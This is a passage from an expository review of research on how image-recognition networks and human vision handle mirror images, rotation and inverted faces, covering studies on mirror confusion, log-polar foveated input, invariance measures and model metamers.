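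Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, looked for mirror confusion and a dozen other effects in networks. They ran each picture through VGG16 and recorded the values in every layer. The distance between two pictures is then the distance between their two lists of values, and it shows how different the pictures are to that layer. Let d(LR) be the distance between an object and its left-right mirror image, and d(TB) the distance between the object and its top-bottom mirror image. Then

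mirror confusion index = (d(TB) − d(LR)) / (d(TB) + d(LR))

If the distances are 12 for top-bottom and 8 for left-right, the index is 4/20, or 0.2. An index of zero means no preference, and the index is positive in people and monkeys.

Long, thin objects could distort this measure, because a flip may change a tall object and a wide one by different amounts. Jacob and colleagues therefore used 50 objects, each in its normal position and after a quarter turn. If a layer simply copied the pixels and an object gave distances of 12 and 8, the turned object would give 8 and 12, and the two indices, 0.2 and −0.2, would cancel. A positive average must therefore come from the network's processing of the pictures.

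The index rose steadily through the layers of the trained VGG16 but did not rise in a VGG16 with random weights. Four other trained networks also showed mirror confusion. The table lists this result with some of the other effects. Jacob and colleagues counted an effect as present if the difference in the last layer was in the same direction as in people or monkeys, whatever its size.

| Effect in people or monkeys | VGG16, random weights | VGG16, trained | Trained networks with the effect |
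|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right mirror images look more alike than top-bottom ones | No | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Altered faces look odd only when upright (Thatcher effect) | No | No | 1 of 5 |
| Objects are harder to recognise in an unlikely setting | No | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Differences in length matter in proportion to length (Weber's law) | No | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| Overall shape stands out more than small parts | Yes | No | 0 of 5 |
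| Differences in three-dimensional shape stand out | No | No | 0 of 5 |

In the Thatcher effect, a face whose eyes and mouth have been turned upside down looks grotesque when the face is upright but almost normal when the whole picture is inverted. A network shows the effect if its representations of the normal and altered faces are further apart when the faces are upright than when they are inverted. Jacob and colleagues tested this with 20 faces. Networks trained to name objects mostly did not show the effect in their last layer, although it appeared briefly in VGG16's middle layers. A network with VGG16's design but trained to identify people showed it strongly. The effect therefore seems to need practice with upright faces, while mirror confusion appears after ordinary training on objects.

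The comparison with a network that has random weights rules out the network's design as the sole cause of mirror confusion. It doesn't show which part of the training is responsible, because VGG16's standard training includes a mirrored copy of each picture.

### Symmetric objects

A different measurement suggests that networks confuse mirror images less than people do. Pramod and Arun (2020), in *Improving Machine Vision Using Human Perceptual Representations*, measured how different 26,675 pairs of objects look to people. Their 269 volunteers saw 16 pictures in a grid, 15 of them identical, and pressed a key to show which side the odd one was on. The more alike two objects look, the longer this takes. Pramod and Arun defined the distance between two objects as one divided by the search time, so a half-second search gives a distance of 2 and a two-second search gives 0.5.

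They compared these distances with those from 23 computer models. VGG16 did best, accounting for 55% of the variation that any model could explain, and 63% after they re-weighted its features to fit the human data. Compared with people, the models tended to put an object and its mirror image too far apart, and symmetric objects, whose two halves mirror each other, too close to one another.

Pramod and Arun then tried to correct the second error. For a picture A, they calculated the strength of symmetry as

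S = 1 − Σ|A − flip(A)| / Σ|A + flip(A)|

where flip(A) is the mirrored picture and the sums run over all pixels. S is 1 for a perfectly symmetric object and 0 for one that doesn't overlap with its mirror image at all. They calculated S for mirror lines at eight angles and trained a simple classifier on these eight scores. They trained another on VGG16's features, and a third to combine the answers of the first two. The task was to tell the pictures of one ImageNet category from pictures of the others, for each of the thousand categories in turn.

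Accuracy rose by only 0.8 points on average, and the median category went from 94% to 95%. The gain was 3 points or more in 101 categories, and as much as 10 for coils. Each category had only 50 test pictures, so some of the larger gains could be chance. The average gain was 0.13 points on a second collection, with a network that finds objects within scenes.

It is also unclear whether the gain came from information the network lacked. When Pramod and Arun gave the symmetry scores and the network's features to a single classifier, accuracy did not improve. Adding a second classifier can help for reasons unrelated to symmetry, such as by correcting the first one's errors. Repeating the procedure with average brightness or another simple measurement in place of symmetry would show how much of the gain is due to symmetry.

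If symmetric objects are farther apart for an observer than asymmetric ones, the observer probably treats mirrored parts alike, as a simplified case shows. Suppose an observer responds in the same way to a part on the left of an object and to its mirror image on the right, and adds up the responses to the object's two parts. Suppose also that four parts, A to D, each produce a response of length 1 at right angles to the others. The symmetric objects AA and BB are then √8, or about 2.8, apart, because the difference between A and B counts twice. The asymmetric objects AB and CD are only 2 apart. If the observer's responses to left and right parts are instead unrelated, both distances are 2, and symmetric objects have no advantage.

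Pramod and Arun tested this kind of object, with seven different parts that could sit at either end of a stem. For people, the average distance was 1.36 between symmetric objects and 1.16 between asymmetric ones that shared no part, a ratio of 1.17. For VGG16, the distances were 0.74 and 0.61, a ratio of 1.21. Pramod and Arun report a larger symmetry advantage in people than in VGG16, but the ratio of these averages is slightly higher for the network. The advantage seems about equal in people and VGG16, at least for this set of objects.

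### How a network comes to ignore left and right

Farzmahdi and colleagues propose a mechanism that could produce mirror tolerance in both networks and brains. They start from a chain of areas in the monkey's temporal lobe that respond to faces. In the middle areas, ML and MF, a cell responds to a face seen from a particular angle. In a later area, AL, many cells respond equally to the left and right profile but differently to a frontal view. In the last area, AM, cells respond to a person's identity from almost any angle. A face has two matching halves, so a right profile is nearly the mirror image of a left one. These AL cells therefore tolerate horizontal flips but not every change of view.

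To look for the same pattern in networks, Farzmahdi and colleagues made images of 225 three-dimensional objects, each seen from nine angles between the left and right profiles. For each layer of AlexNet, they calculated how different its responses to each pair of views were. They then swapped one view in each pair for its mirror view, recalculated the differences, and correlated the two sets. The correlation is high if a layer distinguishes between views but not between mirrored ones. For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, it was below 0.1 in all the convolutional layers and jumped to above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, where each value draws on the whole picture. For cars and boats, it was already high in the early layers, since their front and back halves also roughly match. An untrained AlexNet showed no such jump.

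The explanation combines equivariance and pooling. Let x be a picture, g a horizontal flip, and f(x) the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Suppose f is equivariant in a strict sense, so that flipping the picture simply flips each map:

f(g(x)) = g(f(x))

Let h be a pooling step that averages each map over all its positions. An average does not depend on the order of the values, so h(g(z)) = h(z) for any map z. Putting the two together gives

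h(f(g(x))) = h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x))

The pooled response is the same for the picture and its mirror image, and so it is invariant to the flip.

In a small example, a face in left profile spans a row of four positions, with its nose at the far left. One filter responds to noses that point left and gives the map (6, 0, 0, 0). Another responds to noses that point right and gives (0, 0, 0, 0). In the mirrored picture the nose is at the far right and points right, so the maps are (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 6). Averaging each map gives 1.5 and 0 for the original, and 0 and 1.5 for the mirror image. Pooling alone does not make the response invariant, because mirroring swaps the two filters' averages.

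If a filter in a deeper layer adds the two maps, it responds to a nose pointing either way. It gives (6, 0, 0, 0) for the original and (0, 0, 0, 6) for the mirror image, and the average is 1.5 for both. A frontal view contains no nose in profile, so it gives 0. Like the cells in AL, this unit distinguishes a profile from a frontal view but doesn't distinguish the two profiles from each other.

The measurements fit this account. In the trained AlexNet, equivariance to horizontal flips increased from layer to layer. It was weaker for vertical flips and weakest for quarter turns, both with the rendered objects and with ImageNet photographs. When Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the first fully connected layer with plain averaging, mirror views still got nearly equal responses. The real layer has a separate weight for each position, but its learned weights are close enough to symmetric to have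 the same effect. With weights of 2, 1, 1 and 2 for the four positions, the deeper map in the example gives a sum of 12 for both pictures.

Networks respond similarly to mirrored views mainly because of local features. Farzmahdi and colleagues kept only the quarter of an object's pixels that contributed most to the responses, then moved those pieces to random places. The responses to mirrored views stayed similar, so to respond this way a network needs only to recognise parts such as a wheel or a nose facing either way.

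They also compared AlexNet with recordings from monkeys that had looked at 25 people's faces from five angles. Responses in ML and MF resembled those in the network's last convolutional layers. Responses in AL resembled those in the first fully connected layer, where mirror tolerance appeared. They split the network's responses into a part that stayed the same when the image was flipped and a part that changed. The first part accounted for nearly all of the resemblance to AL and AM, while the second contributed more to the resemblance to ML and MF.

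This shows that object recognition and pooling are enough to produce such responses in a network, but the brain may produce them differently. An older explanation is that wiring between the two halves of the brain links cells at mirrored positions. *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* also cites recordings from infant monkeys whose cells already responded to both a face and its mirror image, so any learning must happen early. Based on the recognition and pooling mechanism, Farzmahdi and colleagues expect cells like those in AL to exist for other two-sided objects, in areas that don't specialise in faces, even for objects an animal has never seen. The wiring explanation would not lead to this prediction in the same way.

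### Flipped copies or two-sided objects

Networks are usually trained on flipped copies of images, which is a simpler explanation for their mirror tolerance and doesn't require two-sided objects. Results from AlexNet and VGG16 can't distinguish between the explanations, because both networks were trained on flipped copies and on many two-sided objects, such as animals and vehicles.

Farzmahdi and colleagues separated the two by training four networks of the same design on different pictures. The first learned from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with no flipped copies or other alterations. The other three learned to read digits from photographs of house numbers.

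| Training pictures | Label of a mirrored picture | Equal responses to mirrored faces |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles, no flipped copies | Same, since they face both ways | High |
| House numbers, unaltered | No mirrored digits added | Very low |
| House numbers, half of them flipped | Same digit | High |
| House numbers, half of them flipped | A new category | Low |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because the pictures are identical and only the labels differ. The network became tolerant of mirror images when it had to give a digit and its mirror image the same answer, but not when it only saw the mirrored digits. The third row amounts to ordinary training on flipped copies, so that method is enough to produce the tolerance. It also shows that the objects need not be left-right symmetric, since a 7 is not.

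The first row shows that flipped copies aren't necessary. Some horses in the photographs face left and others right, under the same label, and this was apparently enough. Neither this network nor those trained on house numbers had learned to recognise faces. The first row is also the closest to human experience, because people see horses from both sides but don't grow up with mirrored copies of scenes. But photographs of animals differ from house numbers in many other ways, so a stricter test would be to train a network on the same photographs with left-facing and right-facing animals in separate categories.

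Pramod and Arun's results suggest that flipped copies in the training data produce the advantage for symmetric objects. When they trained a VGG16 from scratch on ImageNet without altered copies, the advantage disappeared, with average distances of 1.92 between symmetric objects and 1.96 between the others. Objects with the same left part clustered together, separately from those with the same right part, as expected if responses to the two sides are unrelated. Yet ImageNet contains many animals facing both ways, so by Farzmahdi and colleagues' account this network should have treated mirrored parts alike.

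The two results may not conflict. Pramod and Arun measured how far apart symmetric shapes were, which is only an indirect sign of mirror tolerance, and their shapes were unlike anything in the training photographs. Their network also seems to have been trained without any of the usual image alterations, which include random crops and flips, and it recognised only 56% of ImageNet's test pictures, against 76% for the standard version. Random crops move objects around the frame, so a network trained without them may tie its responses to particular positions. That alone could make its responses to left and right parts unrelated.

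The vision transformer complicates the simple explanation too. Researchers normally train transformers on flipped copies, but the one that Farzmahdi and colleagues tested did not develop the AL-like pattern that appeared in every convolutional network they tested. A network can give a picture and its mirror image the same label while its layers respond to them differently, so correct labels on flipped pictures are weak evidence for the mechanism. To separate the causes, a researcher could train VGG16 on ImageNet twice, with random crops both times but flipped copies only once, and compare the mirror confusion index of the two networks layer by layer.

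## Networks whose input is sampled like the retina

The networks described so far got most of their tolerance of rotation from their training pictures. Another approach is to rearrange the input so that rotating a picture only shifts the rearranged version, because convolutional networks already cope well with shifts. Jérémie, Daucé and Perrinet (2026), in *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, do this with a map modelled on the eye, which samples the centre of gaze finely and the surroundings coarsely.

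### How the map turns a rotation into a shift

Any point in a picture has a distance r from the fixation point, the spot at which the eye is looking, and an angle θ around it. The log-polar map places the point at

(log r, θ)

A rotation by α around the fixation point moves each point of the map from (log r, θ) to (log r, θ + α). A zoom by a factor s moves it to (log r + log s, θ), because log(sr) = log r + log s. Every point moves by the same amount, so the whole map shifts along the θ axis for a rotation and along the log r axis for a zoom.

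For example, if distance is measured in units of half the picture's width and logarithms are to base 2, a dog's eye at distance 0.5 and angle 30° lands at (−1, 30°), and its nose, at distance 0.25 and angle 100°, lands at (−2, 100°). After a quarter turn anticlockwise, the eye is at (−1, 120°) and the nose at (−2, 190°). The eye moves twice as far as the nose in the picture, and in a different direction, but both move by 90° in the map. An ear at 300° would move to 390°, which is the same as 30°, so it would leave the map at one edge and re-enter at the other.

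Jérémie and colleagues sample 224 angles and 224 distances, so a quarter turn of the picture shifts the map by 56 columns. The distances run from 1/32 of the half-width to the edge of the picture. The map has to leave out the exact centre because no rotation or zoom can move that point (*Warped Convolutions*, 2016). Half of the rows cover the innermost 3% of the circle's area, so the map loses a lot of detail further out.

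### Why convolution and pooling then give tolerance

Convolution is equivariant to shifts, so when the log-polar map shifts, the feature maps shift with it. ResNet, the network that Jérémie and colleagues used, then averages each of its last feature maps over all positions, which removes the shift. The last layer therefore receives nearly the same numbers whatever the angle of the picture.

The values are not exactly the same, because ResNet reduces the 224 columns to 7. Only rotations by multiples of about 51° shift the final maps by a whole number of columns, so other rotations can change the values slightly.

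Filters also have to match different patterns in a log-polar map, because the direction of an edge in the map depends on where the edge lies around the fixation point. A filter for vertical edges therefore responds to vertical edges in only some parts of the picture. In *FOVI*, Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026) think this is why a vision transformer trained on ordinary pictures adapted poorly to log-polar ones. It classified 64% of ImageNet pictures correctly from a single log-polar glance, compared with 69% when the same number of pixels was spread evenly.

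### What the study found

Jérémie and colleagues took a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet and re-trained two versions of it on the same thousand categories. One version received log-polar maps, and the other received ordinary pictures cropped to a circle, so that both inputs covered the same part of the scene and rotation left no empty corners. The re-training they describe did not include rotated pictures.

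They re-trained each version first on whole pictures and then on pictures cropped tightly around the labelled object, which put the object at the fixation point. They tested the networks on 50,000 other pictures, rotated in steps of 15 degrees. The table shows accuracy on upright pictures, at the angle where average accuracy was lowest (around 160 degrees for the ordinary networks), and with each picture turned to the angle at which the network did worst on it.

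| Network | Upright | Lowest average over angles | Worst angle for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no re-training | 81.7% | 66.8% | 46.1% |
| Ordinary input, whole pictures | 78.5% | 64.3% | 39.3% |
| Ordinary input, centred objects | 82.5% | 68.1% | 37.4% |
| Log-polar input, whole pictures | 74.3% | 71.6% | 47.0% |
| Log-polar input, centred objects | 77.4% | 76.4% | 55.4% |

The ordinary networks lost 14 or 15 points of accuracy at their worst angle, and the log-polar ones lost 1 to 3. These drops are calculated by subtraction, and some differ by a point or so from those that Jérémie and colleagues state. On upright images, the log-polar networks were 4 to 5 points less accurate than the ordinary ones. In the preprint, Jérémie and colleagues (2024) report a larger gap for smaller networks, about 10 points for ResNet-18.

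The last column shows that the log-polar network is not invariant, although its average curve is almost flat. Choosing the worst angle for each picture lowered its accuracy by 22 points, so it must have got at least 22% of the pictures right when upright and wrong at some other angle. These errors cancelled out in the average because other pictures became easier when turned. But the ordinary network with centred objects lost 45 points, about twice as much.

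The original network may also have been more tolerant than a typical one. Its 81.7% accuracy is close to the 81.9% that PyTorch's *how to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* gives for its newer ResNet-101 weights. The recipe for those weights uses TrivialAugment, which by default rotates some training pictures by up to 135 degrees. If Jérémie and colleagues used those weights, every network in the table had been trained on rotated pictures before the re-training. That would fit the dip near 160 degrees, just outside the range of those rotations, although accuracy might also recover at 180 degrees because a half turn keeps horizontal edges horizontal and vertical edges vertical. Training both versions from scratch on upright pictures would show how much tolerance the map alone provides.

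### What happens when the fixation point moves

The map depends heavily on the fixation point. Suppose an object has one part 0.1 to the right of the fixation point and another 0.5 to the right, both at an angle of 0°. If the fixation point moves 0.2 to the right, the first part is now 0.1 to its left, at 180°, so it moves half the width of the map. The second part stays at 0° and only gets closer to the fixation point. No single shift describes both changes, so convolution and pooling can't undo them.

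Jérémie and colleagues tested the effect of the fixation point by placing it at each position of an 11 by 11 grid. When they used the worst position for each picture, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 10.1% for the log-polar network with centred objects, and from 82.5% to 57.5% for the ordinary one. On average, the log-polar network was most accurate with fixation points near the middle of the picture, while the ordinary one did about equally well everywhere. ImageNet's photographers usually put the main object in the middle, which helps the log-polar network even on whole pictures.

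People solve this problem by moving their eyes. Jérémie and colleagues imitated an eye movement by choosing the grid position at which the network gave the correct label the highest probability. Accuracy rose to about 96% for both versions. This is an upper limit, because the search used the correct label and could choose among 121 views. The log-polar network's best position fell on the object more often than the ordinary network's (85% against 79%), so its sensitivity to position can also help locate objects.

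Other networks learn where to look without being told. In *FoAViS*, Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) trained a log-polar network to choose its own fixation points while it learned to classify pictures. It did better than a network trained on random fixation points and, like people, tended not to return to places it had just looked at.

### The missing comparison with people

Jérémie and colleagues write that ordinary networks tolerate rotation less well than people do, citing Rousselet and colleagues and Guyonneau and colleagues. They don't plot human results next to their curves, and their thousand labels are too many for a person to choose from. They also tested the networks on a collection of animal photographs, but didn't rotate the photographs.

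A direct comparison would show people and both networks the same circular pictures at the same angles, with the same short list of possible answers. People would look at the centre of the picture during a brief, masked display. The earlier studies suggest that people would probably lose about 4 points when looking for animals and 5 to 10 when choosing among sixteen categories. The log-polar network lost only 1 to 3 points with a thousand categories, so it may well be more tolerant than people, whose losses an account of human vision also has to explain.

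The comparison should also vary where people look, because the log-polar account predicts that this matters. A rotation shifts the map without otherwise changing it only if the picture turns around the fixation point. Suppose a picture is centred one unit to the right of where someone is looking, and makes a quarter turn anticlockwise around its own centre. A point 0.2 to the right of that centre moves from 0° to 11° in the map, while a point 0.2 above the centre moves from 11° to 0°. The points move in opposite directions, so the picture has turned within the map as well, and the network has the same difficulty as with a rotated picture that hasn't been mapped.

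The log-polar map can't explain why people's accuracy was stable at every angle of rotation in Guyonneau and colleagues' experiment, because both scenes appeared to the side of where they were looking.

### How closely the eye and cortex follow the map

The map has a basis in anatomy. The retina's cones, the receptors for sharp vision, are densest at the centre of gaze, and about half of the primary visual cortex processes the central 10 degrees of the visual field, according to Cottrell, Kulkarni and Gahl (2024), in *Euclidean coordinates are the wrong prior for models of primate vision*. Brain scans show a similar arrangement in the next two visual areas.

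Blauch and colleagues describe a closer approximation to the primary visual cortex. If z = x + iy is a point's position as a complex number, the cortex places it at roughly

log(z + a)

where a is a small constant, about half a degree of the visual field in their main model. Far from the centre of gaze, z is much larger than a, and the formula is close to log z = log r + iθ, the log-polar map. Close to the centre, it is approximately log a + z/a, which is just an enlarged copy of the picture. A rotation there remains a rotation. The map therefore helps least where sight is sharpest, though this matters little for an object that fills several degrees.

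The cortex also splits the map along the vertical midline between the two hemispheres, so rotating an image moves parts of it from one side of the brain to the other. Real maps are less regular than the formula. *Quantification of Planar Cortical Magnification with Optimal Transport and Topological Smoothing* (2025) notes that simple models miss asymmetries and differences between people.

A more realistic map may not turn a rotation into a simple shift. Blauch and colleagues built a network whose samples are spaced as they are in the cortex, and whose receptive fields (the regions of the picture to which its units respond) have shapes like those recorded in monkeys. They also aligned its filters so that a filter for vertical edges responds to vertical edges everywhere in the picture. With these filters, a rotation no longer just shifts the same responses. Any such map only rearranges the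 picture. The tolerance comes from using the same filters at every angle and then pooling over all angles, and the anatomy of the retina doesn't show that the brain does this.

### Faces and letters

People have much more trouble with upside-down faces than with most other upside-down things, whereas tolerance should be about equal for all objects if it came entirely from the map. Gahl, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Expertise Explains Image Inversion Effects*, argue that the log-polar map can explain this difference. The cortex is a flat sheet, so a half turn of the image pushes some features off one edge of the map and back in at the other. The features stay intact, but a nose that was next to the left eye is now next to the right one. This would matter most for telling apart similar things, such as faces, which depends on how the parts are arranged.

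Gahl and colleagues trained a log-polar ResNet-50 and an ordinary one from scratch to recognise 128 people, with training pictures tilted by at most 15 degrees. On upside-down faces, the log-polar network got about 30% right, according to Cottrell and colleagues, and the ordinary one about 5%. Turning the images upside down reduced the log-polar network's accuracy by a similar share on car models and dog breeds, and by much less on everyday categories such as ladles and screwdrivers. Gahl and colleagues had no direct evidence that the network used the arrangement of parts. They chose most of the everyday objects because people see them at many angles, so the orientation of objects in the training pictures could explain some of the difference between categories.

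These losses are hard to reconcile with the nearly flat curves of Jérémie and colleagues, whose thousand categories include many dog breeds. They joined the two edges of the map inside the network but report that this made little difference. Their starting weights may matter more if they came from training on rotated pictures. Splitting their rotation results by category would show whether their log-polar network also loses accuracy on dog breeds.

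Later work suggests that the log-polar map alone does not reproduce people's difficulty with upside-down images, even for faces. In *Re-Modeling the Inverted Face Effect for Unfamiliar Faces*, Cottrell and Kapoor (2025) had their log-polar network store new faces and then recognise them, as people do in memory experiments. It did about as well with upside-down faces as with upright ones. They had to add a stage trained to pull responses towards those of upright faces before the network showed the human difficulty, so in that model the difficulty comes from experience with upright faces.

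A half turn changes a b into a q and a 6 into a 9. A network that responded the same way at every angle could not tell b from q or 6 from 9, though readers do so easily.

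## Whether equal tolerance means shared representations

The log-polar networks lose little accuracy under rotation because their input turns a rotation into a shift. Jérémie and Perrinet's re-trained VGG16 also loses little, but because its last layer learned to rely on features that rotation changes little. Two networks can therefore be about equally tolerant for different reasons, and a network that tolerates rotation as well as people do may still represent images quite differently from the way people do.

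A representation, in this section, is the pattern of values that a picture produces in one layer of a network or in a group of neurons. A network and people can have similar robustness profiles, meaning similar losses across several transformations, without having similar representations, because several other things can make the profiles similar. Training on rotated copies made the 2018 networks better than people on rotated pictures. Pooling can keep an answer the same when a picture is flipped. The 2007 model matched people with no built-in tolerance of rotation because the question, whether a picture shows an animal, was easy. A ceiling effect can also hide any difference between two observers.

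Two networks can get the same scores on rotated images with different internal representations. For example, one hypothetical network has a single dog detector that responds at any angle. Another has four dog detectors, one for each quarter turn, and answers "dog" if any of them responds. Both get the same scores on dogs turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Now both learn a new animal, the okapi, from upright photographs only. The first network may build its okapi detector from parts that it already recognises at any angle, and then it will recognise an okapi on its side. The second learns only an upright okapi detector, so it misses an okapi on its side. Testing a network on categories that it has never seen transformed can therefore distinguish the two designs when ordinary scores can't.

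### Practice on some categories but not others

Zaidi, Boix and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test in *Is Robustness To Transformations Driven by Invariant Neural Representations?* They trained networks on pictures of every category, transforming about half the pictures in some categories and none in the others. They tested the networks on transformed pictures from both groups, with every category as a possible answer.

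For rotation and greyscale, Zaidi and colleagues used more than 50,000 photographs of 388 people's faces. Each person was a category, and the network was a version of AlexNet. The rotations were quarter turns and half turns. They left rotation and greyscale out of their ImageNet experiments because ImageNet's photographs already show objects at various angles and in various colours.

When very few people appeared transformed in training, the network identified nearly 100% of their transformed photographs correctly but did badly on everyone else's. It had learned a shortcut, because if only one person ever appears upside down in training, the network can identify that person by the orientation and mostly ignore the face. The errors support this explanation, since the network mostly mistook transformed photographs of the other people for someone it had seen transformed. It could therefore recognise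 transformed photographs of the people it had seen transformed without having a representation of faces that stays the same under the transformation.

As training included transformed photographs of more people, the shortcut became less useful. Accuracy on those people fell and accuracy on the others rose, by amounts that varied greatly with the type of change. For colour changes, transformed photographs of a few people were enough to raise accuracy on the others, probably because differences in lighting had already given the network some tolerance. For rotation, accuracy on the others rose by only a few per cent, even when training included rotated photographs of almost everyone.

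Zaidi and colleagues also measured invariance in single units of the network's second-to-last layer. If a unit's activity is a for the original picture and b for the transformed one, its invariance for that picture is

invariance = 1 − |b − a| / (b + a)

A unit with activity of 0.6 for both the original and the transformed picture scores 1. It scores 0.5 if the transformation cuts its activity to 0.2, and 0 if the transformation silences it. Zaidi and colleagues counted only the pictures that made a unit respond clearly, because a unit that is silent for both versions is invariant but useless. This left out 80 to 90% of the units for any one picture. Switching those units off lowered accuracy by less than 1% overall, so the measure covers nearly all the activity the network relied on.

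For every transformation, invariance rose as more people appeared transformed in training, and accuracy on the people not seen transformed rose with invariance. Accuracy on the people seen transformed did not depend on invariance. A high score on rotated pictures is therefore poor evidence of rotation-invariant units when the network was trained on rotated pictures of the same categories.

The rotation result comes only from faces, which people also find hard to tell apart upside down. Someone who practised on upside-down photographs of ten friends might get better at recognising those friends but not upside-down strangers, though Zaidi and colleagues did not test people. The network's failure to generalise may therefore be closer to human behaviour than it seems, at least for faces.

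A version of this test would suit Jérémie and Perrinet's task. Their program altered every kind of training picture, so their results don't show whether tolerance carries over to kinds of animal the network has seen only unaltered. A researcher could retrain the last layer with rotated mammals and buildings, leave all other training pictures upright, and test it on rotated birds, fish and landscapes. Rotating pictures from both classes would stop the network from using rotation as a sign of an animal. A last layer that relied on fur would fail on the rotated fish.

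### Pictures that a network treats as the same

People tolerate rotation, flips and greyscale, and researchers check whether networks do too. The opposite test starts from changes that a network tolerates and checks whether people do. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, using what they call model metamers. These are artificial pictures or sounds that produce the same responses at some stage of a network as a natural picture or sound. The term comes from colour science, where metamers are physically different lights that look the same.

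In a larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues run a natural photograph through a network and record the activity A at one stage. They then run a picture of random noise through the same network, record the activity B at that stage, and calculate the mismatch as the distance between A and B divided by the size of A. A program changes the noise picture little by little to shrink the mismatch, while the network's weights stay fixed. The final picture produces nearly the same activity at that stage as the photograph, though its pixels may be very different.

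The networks pass signals forward only, so two pictures that produce the same responses at one stage also do so at every later stage. If a network correctly labels a photograph of a dog, it must give the photograph's metamer the same label. People who shared the network's invariances up to the matched stage should also see a dog in the metamer.

Feather and colleagues showed people the metamers, each followed by a noise mask, and asked them to choose among sixteen categories. Twenty-two people saw metamers from five standard networks, including AlexNet and VGG-19. Another 21 saw metamers from networks with larger training sets, including CLIP and other vision transformers. People recognised metamers from early stages well, but misclassified those from late stages nearly every time. Metamers from networks trained without labels gave the same result. Some changes to training or design made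 the metamers more recognisable, but in every network the late-stage metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural pictures.

Other networks also struggled to recognize these metamers, and the better they did, the better people did. So the invariances are mostly specific to each network. The task alone can't explain them, because then other networks trained on the same task would share them.

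The claim that a network and a brain represent pictures in the same way covers strange pictures too, so metamers are a fair test of it even though nobody meets them outside a laboratory. The metamer results matter little for predicting how well a network will cope with tilted cameras. Feather and colleagues also made the test lenient, because they asked people only to name the metamer's category, not to find it indistinguishable from the original.

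The metamer test is still one-sided. A network that passes has no invariances that people lack, at least for the pictures tested, but it may lack some that people have. A network that kept every pixel would pass, because its metamers would be copies of the photographs, but it would have no tolerance of rotation. Rotation tests and metamer tests can therefore give opposite results for the same network, so a claim of shared representation needs both.

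### How far a picture can change before the network notices

Metamers stay close to the original at the chosen stage. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked instead for the most extreme changes that a network accepts. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from a reference picture and one output unit, such as the "cup" unit in a ResNet-50. It then searches for pictures that are as far as possible from the reference at a chosen stage (the stretch) but produce almost the same activity in the output unit (the squeeze). A second network generates 50 candidates in each round, and the program derives new ones from the best, for up to 500 rounds.

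What changes in the picture depends on the stage at which the program measures the distance. Stretching the pixels mainly altered lightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer altered texture and colour, and stretching a late layer altered things like the object's pose or the number of objects. In pixel terms, these pictures were further from the reference than rotated, shifted or rescaled copies were, yet they changed the output unit's activity much less than the most extreme of those copies did. So researchers don't usually test the changes that this network tolerated best. However, the pictures matched the reference only loosely in the unit's activity, which still fell by 34% on average when the program stretched the pixels.

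Tausani and colleagues then showed the pictures to 25 people online. Each picture appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by a 20-millisecond blank and a mask, and people chose among twelve categories. Half of the networks' pictures came from a standard ResNet-50 and half from one with adversarial training.

People recognised pictures from the adversarially trained network far more often than those from the standard network. With the adversarially trained network, they did best when the program had stretched the pixels and worse at each deeper stage. With the standard network, they did about equally well on pictures stretched at the pixels or the middle layer, and better on those stretched at the late layer. The gap between the two networks therefore narrowed with depth.

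Six other adversarially trained networks were given the same test, and their accuracy across the types of picture correlated strongly with people's. The table gives their average accuracy on these pictures and on metamers of the same photographs. Chance accuracy is 8%.

| Pictures made from | Method | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Metamers | 98.9% | 88.3% | 12.1% |
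| Standard ResNet-50 | Stretch-and-Squeeze | 22.4% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Metamers | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Stretch-and-Squeeze | 93.6% | 85.7% | 88.8% |

The two methods give sharply different results for the standard network because they hold different things constant. A metamer matched at the pixels is nearly a copy of the photograph, so anyone can recognise it, but one matched at a late layer can have almost any pixels and looks like noise. Stretch-and-Squeeze at the pixels makes the picture as different from the photograph as it can while one output unit keeps responding. At the late layer, it changes the features that the network uses, which seems to leave more of the object recognisable. A report that a network's invariances are or aren't human-like therefore means little unless it specifies the method and the layer.

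The adversarially trained network is the more human-like of the two on both measures. Yet ResNet-50s with the same kind of training did badly on quarter turns in the 2021 benchmark, while people lose little accuracy. So a network can be closer to people than another network is in which changes it ignores, but further from them in how well it tolerates rotation. Ranking networks by metamers instead of rotation scores might almost reverse the order.

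### A failure that people and networks share

Two observers can recognize the same pictures in different ways, and training rewards any way that works. Training doesn't reward failure, so a failure they share needs more explaining than a shared success. Some shared failures are uninformative because the picture is bad, as when a blurred bird is hard for everyone. An upside-down face is a better test because a half turn only reorders the pixels and removes no information, so any loss in accuracy must come from the observer.

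In 1969 Robert Yin tested people's memory for faces and for other things they usually see one way up, such as houses and aeroplanes. They remembered everything less well upside down, especially faces. Yin inferred two factors, a general one that comes from familiarity with the upright view and another specific to faces. Many later researchers took the effect as a sign that the brain processes faces differently from other objects.

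Katharina Dobs and colleagues tested this idea with convolutional networks in 2023. Networks that had learned to tell individual people apart did much worse on upside-down faces than on upright ones. Networks trained to recognise objects did not show this effect, even when they had also learned to detect faces and had seen just as many of them. So the effect depended on learning to identify individuals, not just on seeing faces.

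Two further networks help to explain why. One, trained to distinguish models of car, did worse on upside-down cars. The other, trained to identify people only from upside-down photographs, did better on upside-down faces than on upright ones. The effect follows from training on fine distinctions in one orientation, and faces need not be special. This is close to what Gahl and colleagues found with log-polar networks. It also fits the finding that the VGG16 architecture shows a strong Thatcher effect only after training to identify people.

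The networks also resemble the people in the human experiments in having trouble with inversion when they must tell similar things apart, and much less trouble when they only have to detect that something is there.

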